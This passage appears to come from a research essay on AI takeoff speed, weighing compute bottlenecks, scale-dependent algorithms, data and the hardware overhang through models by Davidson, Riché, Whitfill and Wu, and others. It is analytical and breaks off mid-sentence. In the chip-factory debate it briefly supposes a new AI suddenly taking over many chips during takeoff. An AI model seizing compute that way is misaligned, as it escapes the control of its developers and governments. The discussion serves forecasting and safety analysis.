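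Parallel work also has limits that λ does not capture. Even endless copies of the best researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Yet, as Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation allows almost unlimited progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. The equation worked well for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but takeoff could multiply that number many times over. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment, but its parameters are harder to estimate. Training runs, some of which take three months or more, also set a minimum time between AI generations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines how this minimum affects takeoff.

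Data could slow the loop in other ways. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the quantity of data is a minor problem, since better software gets the same results from less data as well as less compute. Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers have done this by drawing on existing human skills, for instance by paying experts to record how they solve problems. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce examples better than any that exist, which takes time and compute. Similarly, AI systems know today's methods from millions of articles and programs written by people, but no such material will exist for a method that AI has just invented.

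Forethought concludes that these problems would slow the early stages without stopping the acceleration, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If every doubling takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, successive doublings still get shorter. In the equation, this means a smaller δ with the same r. But the argument holds only if the proportional slowdown stays constant. If good data became proportionally harder to make with every generation, the effect would be the same as a higher β, and r could fall below 1. The need for data could also confine the acceleration to certain fields. Chan and colleagues note that AI can test changes to its own software quickly, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slow and costly real-world experiments.

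Some research tasks may be hard to automate, but the basic equation assumes that AI does all of them. Tadepalli's model keeps a fixed number of people for the tasks that AI cannot yet do. Suppose those tasks make up a tenth of the work. If no other work can substitute for them, even infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times as productive as people alone. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, the limit is about 370 times. Research can keep accelerating only if the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking fast enough, although that share never has to reach zero.

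This gives Tadepalli two conditions, one for how fast AI takes over new tasks and one for how fast it becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does. Each has its own version of r. The estimates are 3.45 for new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both values exceed 1 in 49% of simulated cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. A more robust result is that the value for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of cases. On this evidence, diminishing returns to efficiency are more likely to stop the loop than tasks that resist automation.

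Cunningham and colleagues describe how a loop could start and then stall. Suppose that running a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. A low ceiling on one kind of improvement has the same effect. If software already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time, then slows when the part that AI can improve no longer matters much.

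Software as a whole must have a ceiling too, which Davidson and Houlden place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can automate research. They assume that training such an AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, with a range from 100 to a million times. They add 4 to 10 more factors of ten because learning could become more efficient than it is in people, for example through better teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork.

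A ceiling at that height would leave ample room for the 17-month example, in which progress becomes ten times as fast after efficiency rises by fewer than three factors of ten. The slower version, with λ at 0.6, needs six factors of ten, which would take software all the way to the ceiling at the low end of the range. With a ceiling that low, progress in the slower version would start to slow before it became ten times as fast, because r would fall below 1 well before software reached the ceiling.

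## Does progress in algorithms depend on having more hardware?

The objection to early spending assumes that algorithms can keep improving if labs stop adding chips. But nearly all the progress since 2012 came while labs were adding chips quickly, and it may have depended on those chips. Researchers have investigated this by comparing old and new methods at different scales, and by studying how labs trade off researchers against compute.

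### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the newer components each improved training efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few more inventions raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

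Scale appears to account for most of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the main design before 2017, at a range of small sizes. Both improved with more compute, but the Transformers improved faster. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles whenever compute rises tenfold. Extending the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives these gains:

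| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale, and they make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. With 10^16 arithmetic operations for training, about a millionth of the 2023 level, the same inventions would have brought perhaps a 20-fold gain. Hardware improved more than that over a typical decade of Moore's law.

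Efficiency can therefore seem to rise every year even when nobody invents anything. In one example, a series of ever larger Transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to a slightly simpler Transformer.

The 3,360-fold total is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage.

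Josephson (2025) also suggests that progress in algorithms depends on hardware. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI, separates compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until training runs are large. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is compute-dependent. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. In experiments by Josephson and colleagues, three compute-independent advances together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient to train. The Transformer alone brought 10- to 50-fold gains at large scale. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

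The share could be larger than Gundlach and colleagues calculated. They treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a twofold gain at every scale. Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold in one and 20-fold in the other. Tillman also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which taught models to reason at length, depends on scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward its successes. Nobody has measured this dependence cleanly.

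A lab with relatively few chips can still do well. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used almost 31 million hours on better chips for a comparable version of Llama 3.1. Josephson points out that the most valuable of DeepSeek's methods were compute-dependent. DeepSeek had few chips only by the standards of the largest labs, so its success shows that good methods can save a lot of compute at large scale, but not that a lab could have found and tested them at small scale.

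### How compute growth can inflate r

Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, can be too high if they count only researchers, because some of the progress may come from growth in the compute available for experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, counting staff alone would give an r of about 1.3, instead of the 0.96 they got by including compute.

Scale-dependent methods add a second error, because they make progress look larger than it was. Part of the measured gain came from old inventions working better at larger scale, which took no new research. The 3,360-fold gain at 2023 scale is 11.7 doublings, and the 20-fold gain at small scale is 4.3. If the same research effort produced both, r at small scale is 37% of r at 2023 scale. That would lower Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.7, well below the threshold of 1.

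That correction is probably too large. A lab that stopped adding chips now would stay at today's scale, where a new scale-dependent method would give its full benefit immediately. If researchers had had 2023's compute in 2012 and had made the same inventions on the same dates, they would have seen the full 3,360-fold gain, most of it at once when the Transformer appeared. The steady historical rise came partly from growing compute, which spread the benefits of a few big inventions over many years. On a fixed stock of chips, algorithms might instead improve slowly for long periods and then jump. Software progress after automation could therefore be less smooth than the historical record suggests, whatever the value of r.

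Researchers might not have made the same inventions if compute hadn't grown, though. Tillman describes progress as drawing from pools of possible methods, each opening when training runs reach a certain size. Larger runs also make a good method easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so discovering the Transformer would take less research skill than it did in 2017. If compute stopped growing, no new pools would open, and researchers would gradually exhaust the ones they had. But the pools open at that point might be much richer than earlier ones. Tillman concludes that this dependence on scale could either lower or raise the progress we should expect on fixed chips.

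Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show how chips could limit the value of better algorithms:

capability = C × min(A, C)

Here C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. With 10 units of compute, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, and after that better algorithms add nothing. With 100 units of compute, capability can reach 10,000. Ten times as much compute therefore raises maximum capability a hundredfold, because the extra compute also makes better algorithms usable.

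They doubt the real limit is this strict. Labs may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Automated researchers with no prospect of more chips would have much more reason than labs have had to look for methods suited to a fixed stock. Academic groups with small budgets already do some of this work, but it is unclear whether it would replace the gains that came with scale, since no leading lab has had to try.

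Whether algorithmic progress depends on more hardware could determine whether research accelerates at all. In Tadepalli's simulations, a software intelligence explosion happens in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it would lower the 85% figure.

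### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and test questions, which prepared it for the benchmarks used to compare models. Llama 2 can probably recall more from obscure old forum posts, an ability that hardly anybody measures.

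In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public datasets from 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive reading, their results could suggest that most of the progress up to 2024 came from better data collection and filtering, and much less from model design. Epoch AI also considers it possible that better data explains most software progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than about threefold, because most older web datasets were within that range of one another. They ran no data experiments of their own, and they mention a newer dataset whose creators claim a tenfold gain.

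If data explains much of the progress, existing estimates of r attribute to researchers gains that labs partly bought from companies that collect and label data. Adding more automated researchers would not by itself produce those gains. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives only a one-time boost, but that AI might keep producing better material for later stages of training. Forethought's conclusion that data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it depends largely on AI continuing to produce that material.

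### Can researchers replace experiments?

After automation, a lab would have far more researchers but no more chips. How much the extra researchers help depends on whether they can make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose a lab has ten researchers and ten computer clusters, and testing an idea occupies one of each for a week. If ideas can be tested only this way, a hundred researchers will still test only ten a week. But the extra 90 might design experiments that need a tenth of a cluster, or rule out bad ideas by thinking them through. The same ten clusters would then yield more discoveries.

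Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. In the usual formula, with equal weights for simplicity,

research speed = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table shows how research speed changes if research labour (L) grows and compute for experiments (E) stays the same. Both equal 1 at the start.

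| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, compute for experiments is a bottleneck, and the lab cannot go faster than the limit in the last column, however many researchers it adds. But the rows for 0.83 and 1 differ by less than a factor of two when labour grows 100-fold, so a bottleneck can have little visible effect at first.

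Whitfill and Wu worked out what each case means for a software-only acceleration. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that r exceeds 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, a team of human researchers of constant size could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Even with σ below 1, though, a lab could speed up a great deal before reaching the ceiling.

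### Four labs and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each lab and year, they collected the number of employees, average wages and the rental price of the chips the lab probably used, which gave 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. The more labs increased compute per employee in response, the higher σ should be.

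The first version treats raw compute as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labs can replace experiments with researchers quite easily. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so it divides research compute by the compute used to train those models. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

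The estimates conflict because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured by the price of raw compute, they spent more as it got cheaper, which buyers do when an input can easily replace another. Measured by the price of a near-frontier experiment, they spent more even though that price rose faster than wages, which buyers do when they cannot manage without an input.

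The data cannot show which version is right. Labs rarely publish how much compute their researchers use, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. With a constant ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

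The first estimate is not secure either. Calculating compute prices differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights, it would imply a ceiling at about 325 times the starting speed, which is high enough for a very fast takeoff.

Denain and Wu have since given better figures for how companies divide their research compute spending. Final training runs took about 10% at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. OpenAI thus spent about nine dollars on such work for every dollar on final runs, while Whitfill and Wu had assumed a third of a dollar. This gap would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether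 it did.

Such high spending suggests that experiments are valuable to labs today. If labs spend efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much a small increase in that input would help, but not what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold, the case that matters after automation.

### The case against a tight bottleneck

Critics of a software explosion have borrowed estimates of σ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts it at 0.7 for labour and capital, which corresponds to the 0.71 row in the table. If AI research worked the same way, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as now.

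Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the manufacturing figures come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about a millionfold increase. They also cover short periods. Given more time, firms reorganise production around whatever they have in abundance, and long-run growth in whole economies is more consistent with a σ of 1. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

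Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a lab would progress if all its employees were as good as its best one rather than average. Their median answer was a factor of six. That equals the ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure, even though it reflects only differences within the human range. These are guesses, but they suggest that a ceiling of six is too low.

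Davidson's most direct reply is that compute matters to research only because it lets labs run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. The number of experiments therefore grows along with research labor during a software explosion, which loosens the supposed bottleneck. Labs could also shift toward work that needs little compute, such as building better software around existing models. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if every route to progress needed large experiments.

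The reply fails if researchers need experiments near the size of their best models. A lab that doubles its efficiency will probably use the computing power it saves to train a better model, and testing ideas at the new frontier will take as many chips as before. Davidson objects that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

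Josephson thinks this overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. Labs now test ideas on dozens or hundreds of top chips, far fewer than a full training run uses but an enormous number by the standards of a few years ago. Experiments of that size may be enough to show which methods will work at scale. This explains why progress did not slow, but it also weakens the case that a fixed supply of chips would be a bottleneck. If experiments need to be large in absolute terms, but not close in size to the largest training runs, then a lab that stops adding chips can keep running experiments of the same size. It would, however, lose the chance to discover methods whose advantages appear only at sizes it has never reached.

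Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In this range, compute would hardly hold research back until AI labour was about 100,000 times the human contribution. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance to a much smaller burst of three years of progress, so the two estimates are compatible.

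### Slower companies and faster ones

Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches the same question by imagining companies that have the same total compute, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip, but differ in how many people they have and how long those people have to think.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
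| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading lab | Usual mix at a leading lab | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt compares three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp is a future AI company, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, when its AI researchers think 50 times as fast. SlowCorp's disadvantage relative to NormalCorp is roughly as large as NormalCorp's relative to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a full year. If losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by a similar factor, and Greenblatt's best guess is a speedup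 of about 20 times. Anyone who expects a small gain from automation has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping.

The standard formula gives one possible explanation. With σ at 0.71 and equal weights, a lab with a fiftieth of the labour works at a fourteenth of the speed, but a lab with 50 times the labour works only 3.5 times as fast. Greenblatt makes a similar point about a farm that needs both land and water. Losing most of the water ruins the crop, while having a hundred times as much barely helps. The same may be true of labs if they already balance spending on people and chips.

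Greenblatt doubts that algorithmic progress requires labour and compute to stay within a narrow range of balance, because the compute available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and research has stayed productive throughout. A commenter replied that the real bottleneck is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow over that time. The commenter also doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to reasoning models, because models that small are not capable enough for researchers to learn anything from the experiments.

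Greenblatt answered that automated researchers could aim for training runs a thousand times smaller than the largest possible ones and run many experiments close to that size. This would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace, which a company working 20 times as fast could make up in a few months. The commenter accepted that this might work. It would fail if the methods researchers still need appear only at the largest scale, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues make that a serious possibility.

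### What idle chips would add

The value of σ determines how long a reserve of chips matters after automation. The objection is strongest if σ is 1 or higher and the software loop is strong, because better algorithms then soon make up for the missing chips, and early spending changes only the timing of the burst.

If σ is below 1, better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips only up to a point. In the formula, the maximum research speed is proportional to the compute for experiments. With σ at 0.83, research on one unit of compute can never go more than 32 times as fast as at the start, and ten units raise that limit to 320 times. A lab near its limit could therefore multiply its research speed, and accelerate takeoff, by taking over chips that the rest of the economy was using. Earlier software progress would not have made those chips any less valuable. The possible jump would be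 smaller if AI companies had already taken up most of the available chips before AI research was automated.

If near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, the size of training runs matters too. A lab that uses all ten of its units of compute to train the AI that automates its research can then run only one experiment of that size at a time. If it had kept its training runs to one unit until better algorithms made automation possible at that size, it could run ten experiments at once, and its automated researchers would make much faster progress at first. Spending the overhang on bigger training runs would therefore slow this initial progress by leaving less compute for parallel experiments.

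Scale-dependent methods also strengthen the case for early spending. A bigger training run this year reveals some of them, so it uses up part of the software overhang as well as part of the hardware overhang. A lab that waits to scale up until AI research is automated could gain the compute and the methods at almost the same time, because automated researchers would be ready to find them.

On Davidson's best guess for σ, the benefit of automating research early with fewer chips would fade at first, as better algorithms made up for the missing chips, and return once experiments became the bottleneck. A lab with a quarter of the chips would then level off at a quarter of the top speed it could otherwise have reached, unless it could get more chips.

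## Could spending the overhang early make later progress faster?

Spending the overhang early brings the automation of AI research forward to a time when the world has fewer chips, which should slow takeoff. Algorithms would also be less mature at that point, which could speed takeoff up. Some critics think the second effect is stronger.

Their argument assumes that automation arrives at a fixed level of effective compute. Suppose that level is 100, and one lab reaches it with 10 units of chips and algorithms ten times as efficient as today's. Another reaches it with 50 units of chips and algorithms only twice as efficient. The second lab has less hardware left to add, but its automated researchers can still make the fivefold gain in algorithms that the first lab has already made. No lab can reach the threshold with both the hardware and the algorithmic gains used up, because using more of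 one means using less of the other.

The second lab may also have more researchers, since the chips that trained its model can run copies of it as soon as training ends. If Chan and colleagues are right that OpenAI's chips could run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers, a lab with a tenth as many chips could run between 200,000 and 20 million. Even 200,000 is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

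### Riché's model of three overhangs

Maxime Riché used to think that investing early might soften takeoff. When somebody asked why, Riché built the model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, and its results suggested the opposite.

In the model, capability is the sum of three quantities, each counted in factors of ten: the money spent on training, the computation a dollar buys, and the capability software gets from each operation. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches 36, the level at which AI can automate more than about 90% of mental work. Each quantity can improve by only a fixed further amount, called its overhang. Since takeoff always begins at 36, a developer who has used more of the investment overhang by then has used less of the other two combined.

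The speed at the start of takeoff comes from adding up the three pools:

speed = sum of (factors of ten left in the pool × share of the pool used up per year)

All three pools drain at the same slow rate before takeoff and about a hundred times faster afterwards, adjusted for delays such as the time it takes to build a supercomputer. The software pool is the largest and drains fastest.

The rate of software progress also depends on how many AI researchers a developer can run. Riché assumes that a training budget a hundred times larger pays for a model ten times as big, trained on ten times as much data in the same number of months. That training requires a hundred times as much computing power. Each copy of the bigger model needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the developer can run ten times as many copies. Copies tend to duplicate one another's work, so ten times as many do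 only about three times as much research.

Riché then made the investment pool drain three times as fast before takeoff, and ran the model with and without the effect of extra researchers. The results are peak speeds in factors of ten a year:

| | Baseline | Investment used up three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra AI researchers | 25.5 | 28 |
| With the extra AI researchers | 24 | 52 |

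At 24 factors of ten a year, AI would improve a hundredfold every month. It would take three to eight months to cover the distance that Davidson and Houlden put between the first automated researchers and the limits of software. Riché warns against reading much into the absolute numbers and puts more weight on the relative increase.

That increase comes almost entirely from the extra researchers. Leaving more algorithmic improvement undiscovered raises the peak by only about 10% by itself, while the two effects together more than double it. Riché concedes that the model could greatly overestimate the effect of extra researchers. Developers have been getting more out of models by using more compute on each problem, for instance by having the model reason at length. If the first AI that can automate research works like this, each copy will need a lot of compute, and a lab will be able to run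 fewer of them.

Most of the other inputs are arbitrary. Riché chose the early rates so that takeoff would start near 2040, in line with a forecast from Open Philanthropy's 2023 takeoff model, and set the hundredfold speed-up without evidence. The model also measures only the peak speed, so it leaves out the safety research that would not get done if takeoff began sooner. When Riché raised spending in the 2023 model, takeoff became faster too, though Riché says this is clearly not enough to show that the simpler model is right.

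The reverse effect also requires takeoff to arrive while investment is still rising. If investment would have peaked by then anyway, and the extra money doesn't speed up research on chips or algorithms, spending early makes takeoff neither faster nor sooner. It gives people more time to study more capable models, which is a better outcome than most defenders of early spending claim.

Riché concludes, unusually, that work on software efficiency could make takeoff safer, because it uses up the most dangerous pool of untapped gains early. In one example, a developer wraps a model in elaborate software that makes it capable enough to do research a year early, though it costs a thousand times as much to run. The first automated researchers then arrive as a group of ten in 2029 instead of 10,000 in 2030.

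The premium would probably not last long. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model of a given capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold premium would disappear in one to three years, and automated researchers could shorten that by first working to reduce their own running costs. The ten researchers would still give people some advance warning.

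### Davidson's reply: the reserve keeps growing

In a comment on Riché's post, Tom Davidson objected that the model underestimates the benefits of increasing spending quickly because it treats the investment overhang as fixed. He measured the overhang by the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, and the world keeps making more chips. He estimated that the overhang was doubling every couple of years as spending on chip production grew, so a developer who scales up quickly gives it less time to grow.

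Riché noted that the pool grows with the world economy but left this growth out for simplicity. The omission matters because chip production grows much faster than the economy. If the pool doubled every two years for a decade, it would gain one and a half orders of magnitude on top of the four that Riché assumed. Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, which doubles it every 16 months.

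Holding back gives people time to use up more of the software overhang, which slows later progress. It also gives factories time to make more chips, which speeds up later progress if labs can get them. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Two worlds with the same chips

A simple example helps compare the two effects, though its numbers are not a forecast. The world's stock of AI chips starts at 1 unit and grows 3.3-fold a year, roughly its growth rate since 2022 according to Epoch AI. Algorithmic efficiency also starts at 1 and grows threefold a year. AI research becomes fully automated when the effective compute in use reaches 100. In one world, AI developers use every chip. In the other, they use a tenth of the stock until automation, then switch on the rest.

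Once AI research is automated, its speed is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β), as in the earlier growth equation. The table gives speeds relative to a fully automated lab with 1 unit of chips and an algorithmic efficiency of 1, so speeds can be compared within a row but not between rows. The first row of speeds uses Chan and colleagues' λ and β. The second lowers λ to 1 and keeps β the same, and the third uses Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 with the same r as the first.

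| | All chips used | A tenth used | After the rest are switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until automation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chips in use | 11.0 | 3.7 | 36.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 9.1 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| AI research labour | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Speed with λ = 1.4, β = 1.01 | 68 | 22 | 560 |
| Speed with λ = 1, β = 1.01 | 11 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Speed with λ = 0.6, β = 0.43 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 15 |

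The first two columns show the reverse effect. With λ at 1.4 or 1, research at automation is three times as fast in the world that used all its chips, because that world's algorithms are only a third as efficient and the next improvement is easier to find. Extra researchers don't contribute to this difference. Both worlds start with the same amount of AI labour, since the other world's better algorithms let it run each AI researcher on less compute. In Riché's model, most of the effect came from extra researchers, because only investment, not better software, increases their number in that model.

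But when the second world switches on its other chips, its research becomes 25 times as fast if λ is 1.4 and ten times as fast if λ is 1. That is about eight times the first world's speed at automation if λ is 1.4, and about three times if λ is 1. With λ at 1, r is slightly below 1, so software progress would gradually slow after automation instead of accelerating, but the sudden jump would still happen.

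The size of the reserve doesn't change the ranking. At these growth rates, the world that held back ends up progressing faster after using its whole reserve if r is above about 0.5. Most central estimates of r are higher than that, and at those values Davidson's effect is stronger, provided that the lab can get all the chips.

Defenders of early spending can therefore say that it prevents the worst jump and also makes takeoff start more slowly than it would if developers held back and then rushed. This advantage is temporary, because the first world's chip stock keeps growing and a year after automation reaches the 36.5 units that the second world had. If takeoff lasts longer than a year, the smaller stock slows only the early part.

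Critics can answer that nobody has to use the reserve. If the other chips stay out of reach, takeoff in the second world begins a year later and at a third of the speed (a little under two-thirds in the bottom row), so holding back is better on both counts. But the limit has to hold just when the chips have become far more useful to the lab than before. The slower start disappears once developers raise their share of the world's chips from 10% to 22% with λ at 1.4, or to 30% with λ at 1.

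A reader of Riché's post argued that technical constraints determine the speed of takeoff only when nobody is in control. A pause could help secure that control, even if it left more chips idle. The choice between early spending and restraint may therefore depend more on whether governments or developers could enforce a limit during takeoff than on the mathematics of takeoff.

### Using chips is different from building them

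Both worlds in the illustration have the same stock of chips. A developer who pays for new chip factories increases that stock, which is harder to defend as a way of slowing takeoff. People argued about this in February 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips.

In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that Altman's chip plan conflicted with what Altman had written a year earlier. If a smaller compute overhang makes takeoff slower, a huge increase in the supply of compute should make it faster. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise anything like $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of that would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment. Cheaper compute would speed up AI without necessarily helping anyone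 understand it better. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended Lovely's argument in the discussion that followed. He asked readers to compare two worlds in which OpenAI does equally well, one with Altman's chip project and one without. If the danger is that a new AI could suddenly take over a great many chips, making fewer chips is an obvious way to reduce it. People who expect a chip shortage to slow takeoff should want it to last as long as possible.

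Logan Zoellner replied that a takeoff is safer when it starts early and builds up gradually. If capable AI is already in wide use, the first AGI will find fewer unexploited opportunities. Another critic, who worked on AI chips, argued that new chips would go straight into AI clusters, where developers would see at once what bigger models could do. This critic thought the danger came from chips piling up unused, which a steady flow into AI systems would prevent. The critic also expected the new chips to suit only designs much like today's, so a radically different AI could not simply take them over.

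Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. If all the technological progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would be extremely fast. If everyone on Earth instead hibernated for 20 years and then carried on, takeoff would be no faster or slower than before. Takeoff therefore isn't automatically slower when AGI comes sooner, or faster when it comes later. The effect depends on which input people speed up, and whether it is the one limiting AI progress. Zoellner eventually conceded having perhaps taken the idea of an overhang too far, but still thought a long-lasting cap on training runs would be dangerous, because someone could break it and leap ahead.

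Byrnes's argument is stronger when it comes to new factories. In the illustration, suppose that developers use every chip, but the stock grows fivefold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Automation then comes about four months sooner, and with λ at 1.4, research starts 40% faster. Nothing in the example offsets this, because there was no reserve of unused chips to use up. One of Lovely's critics estimated that money invested in early 2024 would take about five years to produce chips. If AI research is automated before then, the chips will also arrive during takeoff, too late to give anyone early experience with strong models.

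The same objection applies to part of Davidson's reply to Riché. Davidson said that spending quickly on hardware research, as well as on training runs and software, would give the reserve less time to grow. But better hardware also makes the reserve grow faster, so spending quickly on hardware research could leave the reserve either smaller or larger.

In practice, spending the hardware overhang is hard to separate from adding to it, because developers who use many chips create demand for more. ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Early spending used up part of the existing overhang but also helped fund a larger one. If OpenAI had released its models later, the world would probably have fewer AI chips today.

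This weakens the comparison between the two worlds, since the one that held back would have had slower chip growth. If its stock only doubled each year, automation would take 3.9 years. With λ at 1.4, switching on the reserve would then raise research speed to about 220 instead of 560. The lower figure is still more than three times the speed in the world that used all its chips. The held-back world would end up slower only if its chip growth fell below about 36% a year. In this example, the case for early spending still holds, but with less than half its original margin.

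### How large is the reserve now?

Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that some 16 million of these were running, if installation takes about three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Its later estimates for the five best-supplied American developers are:

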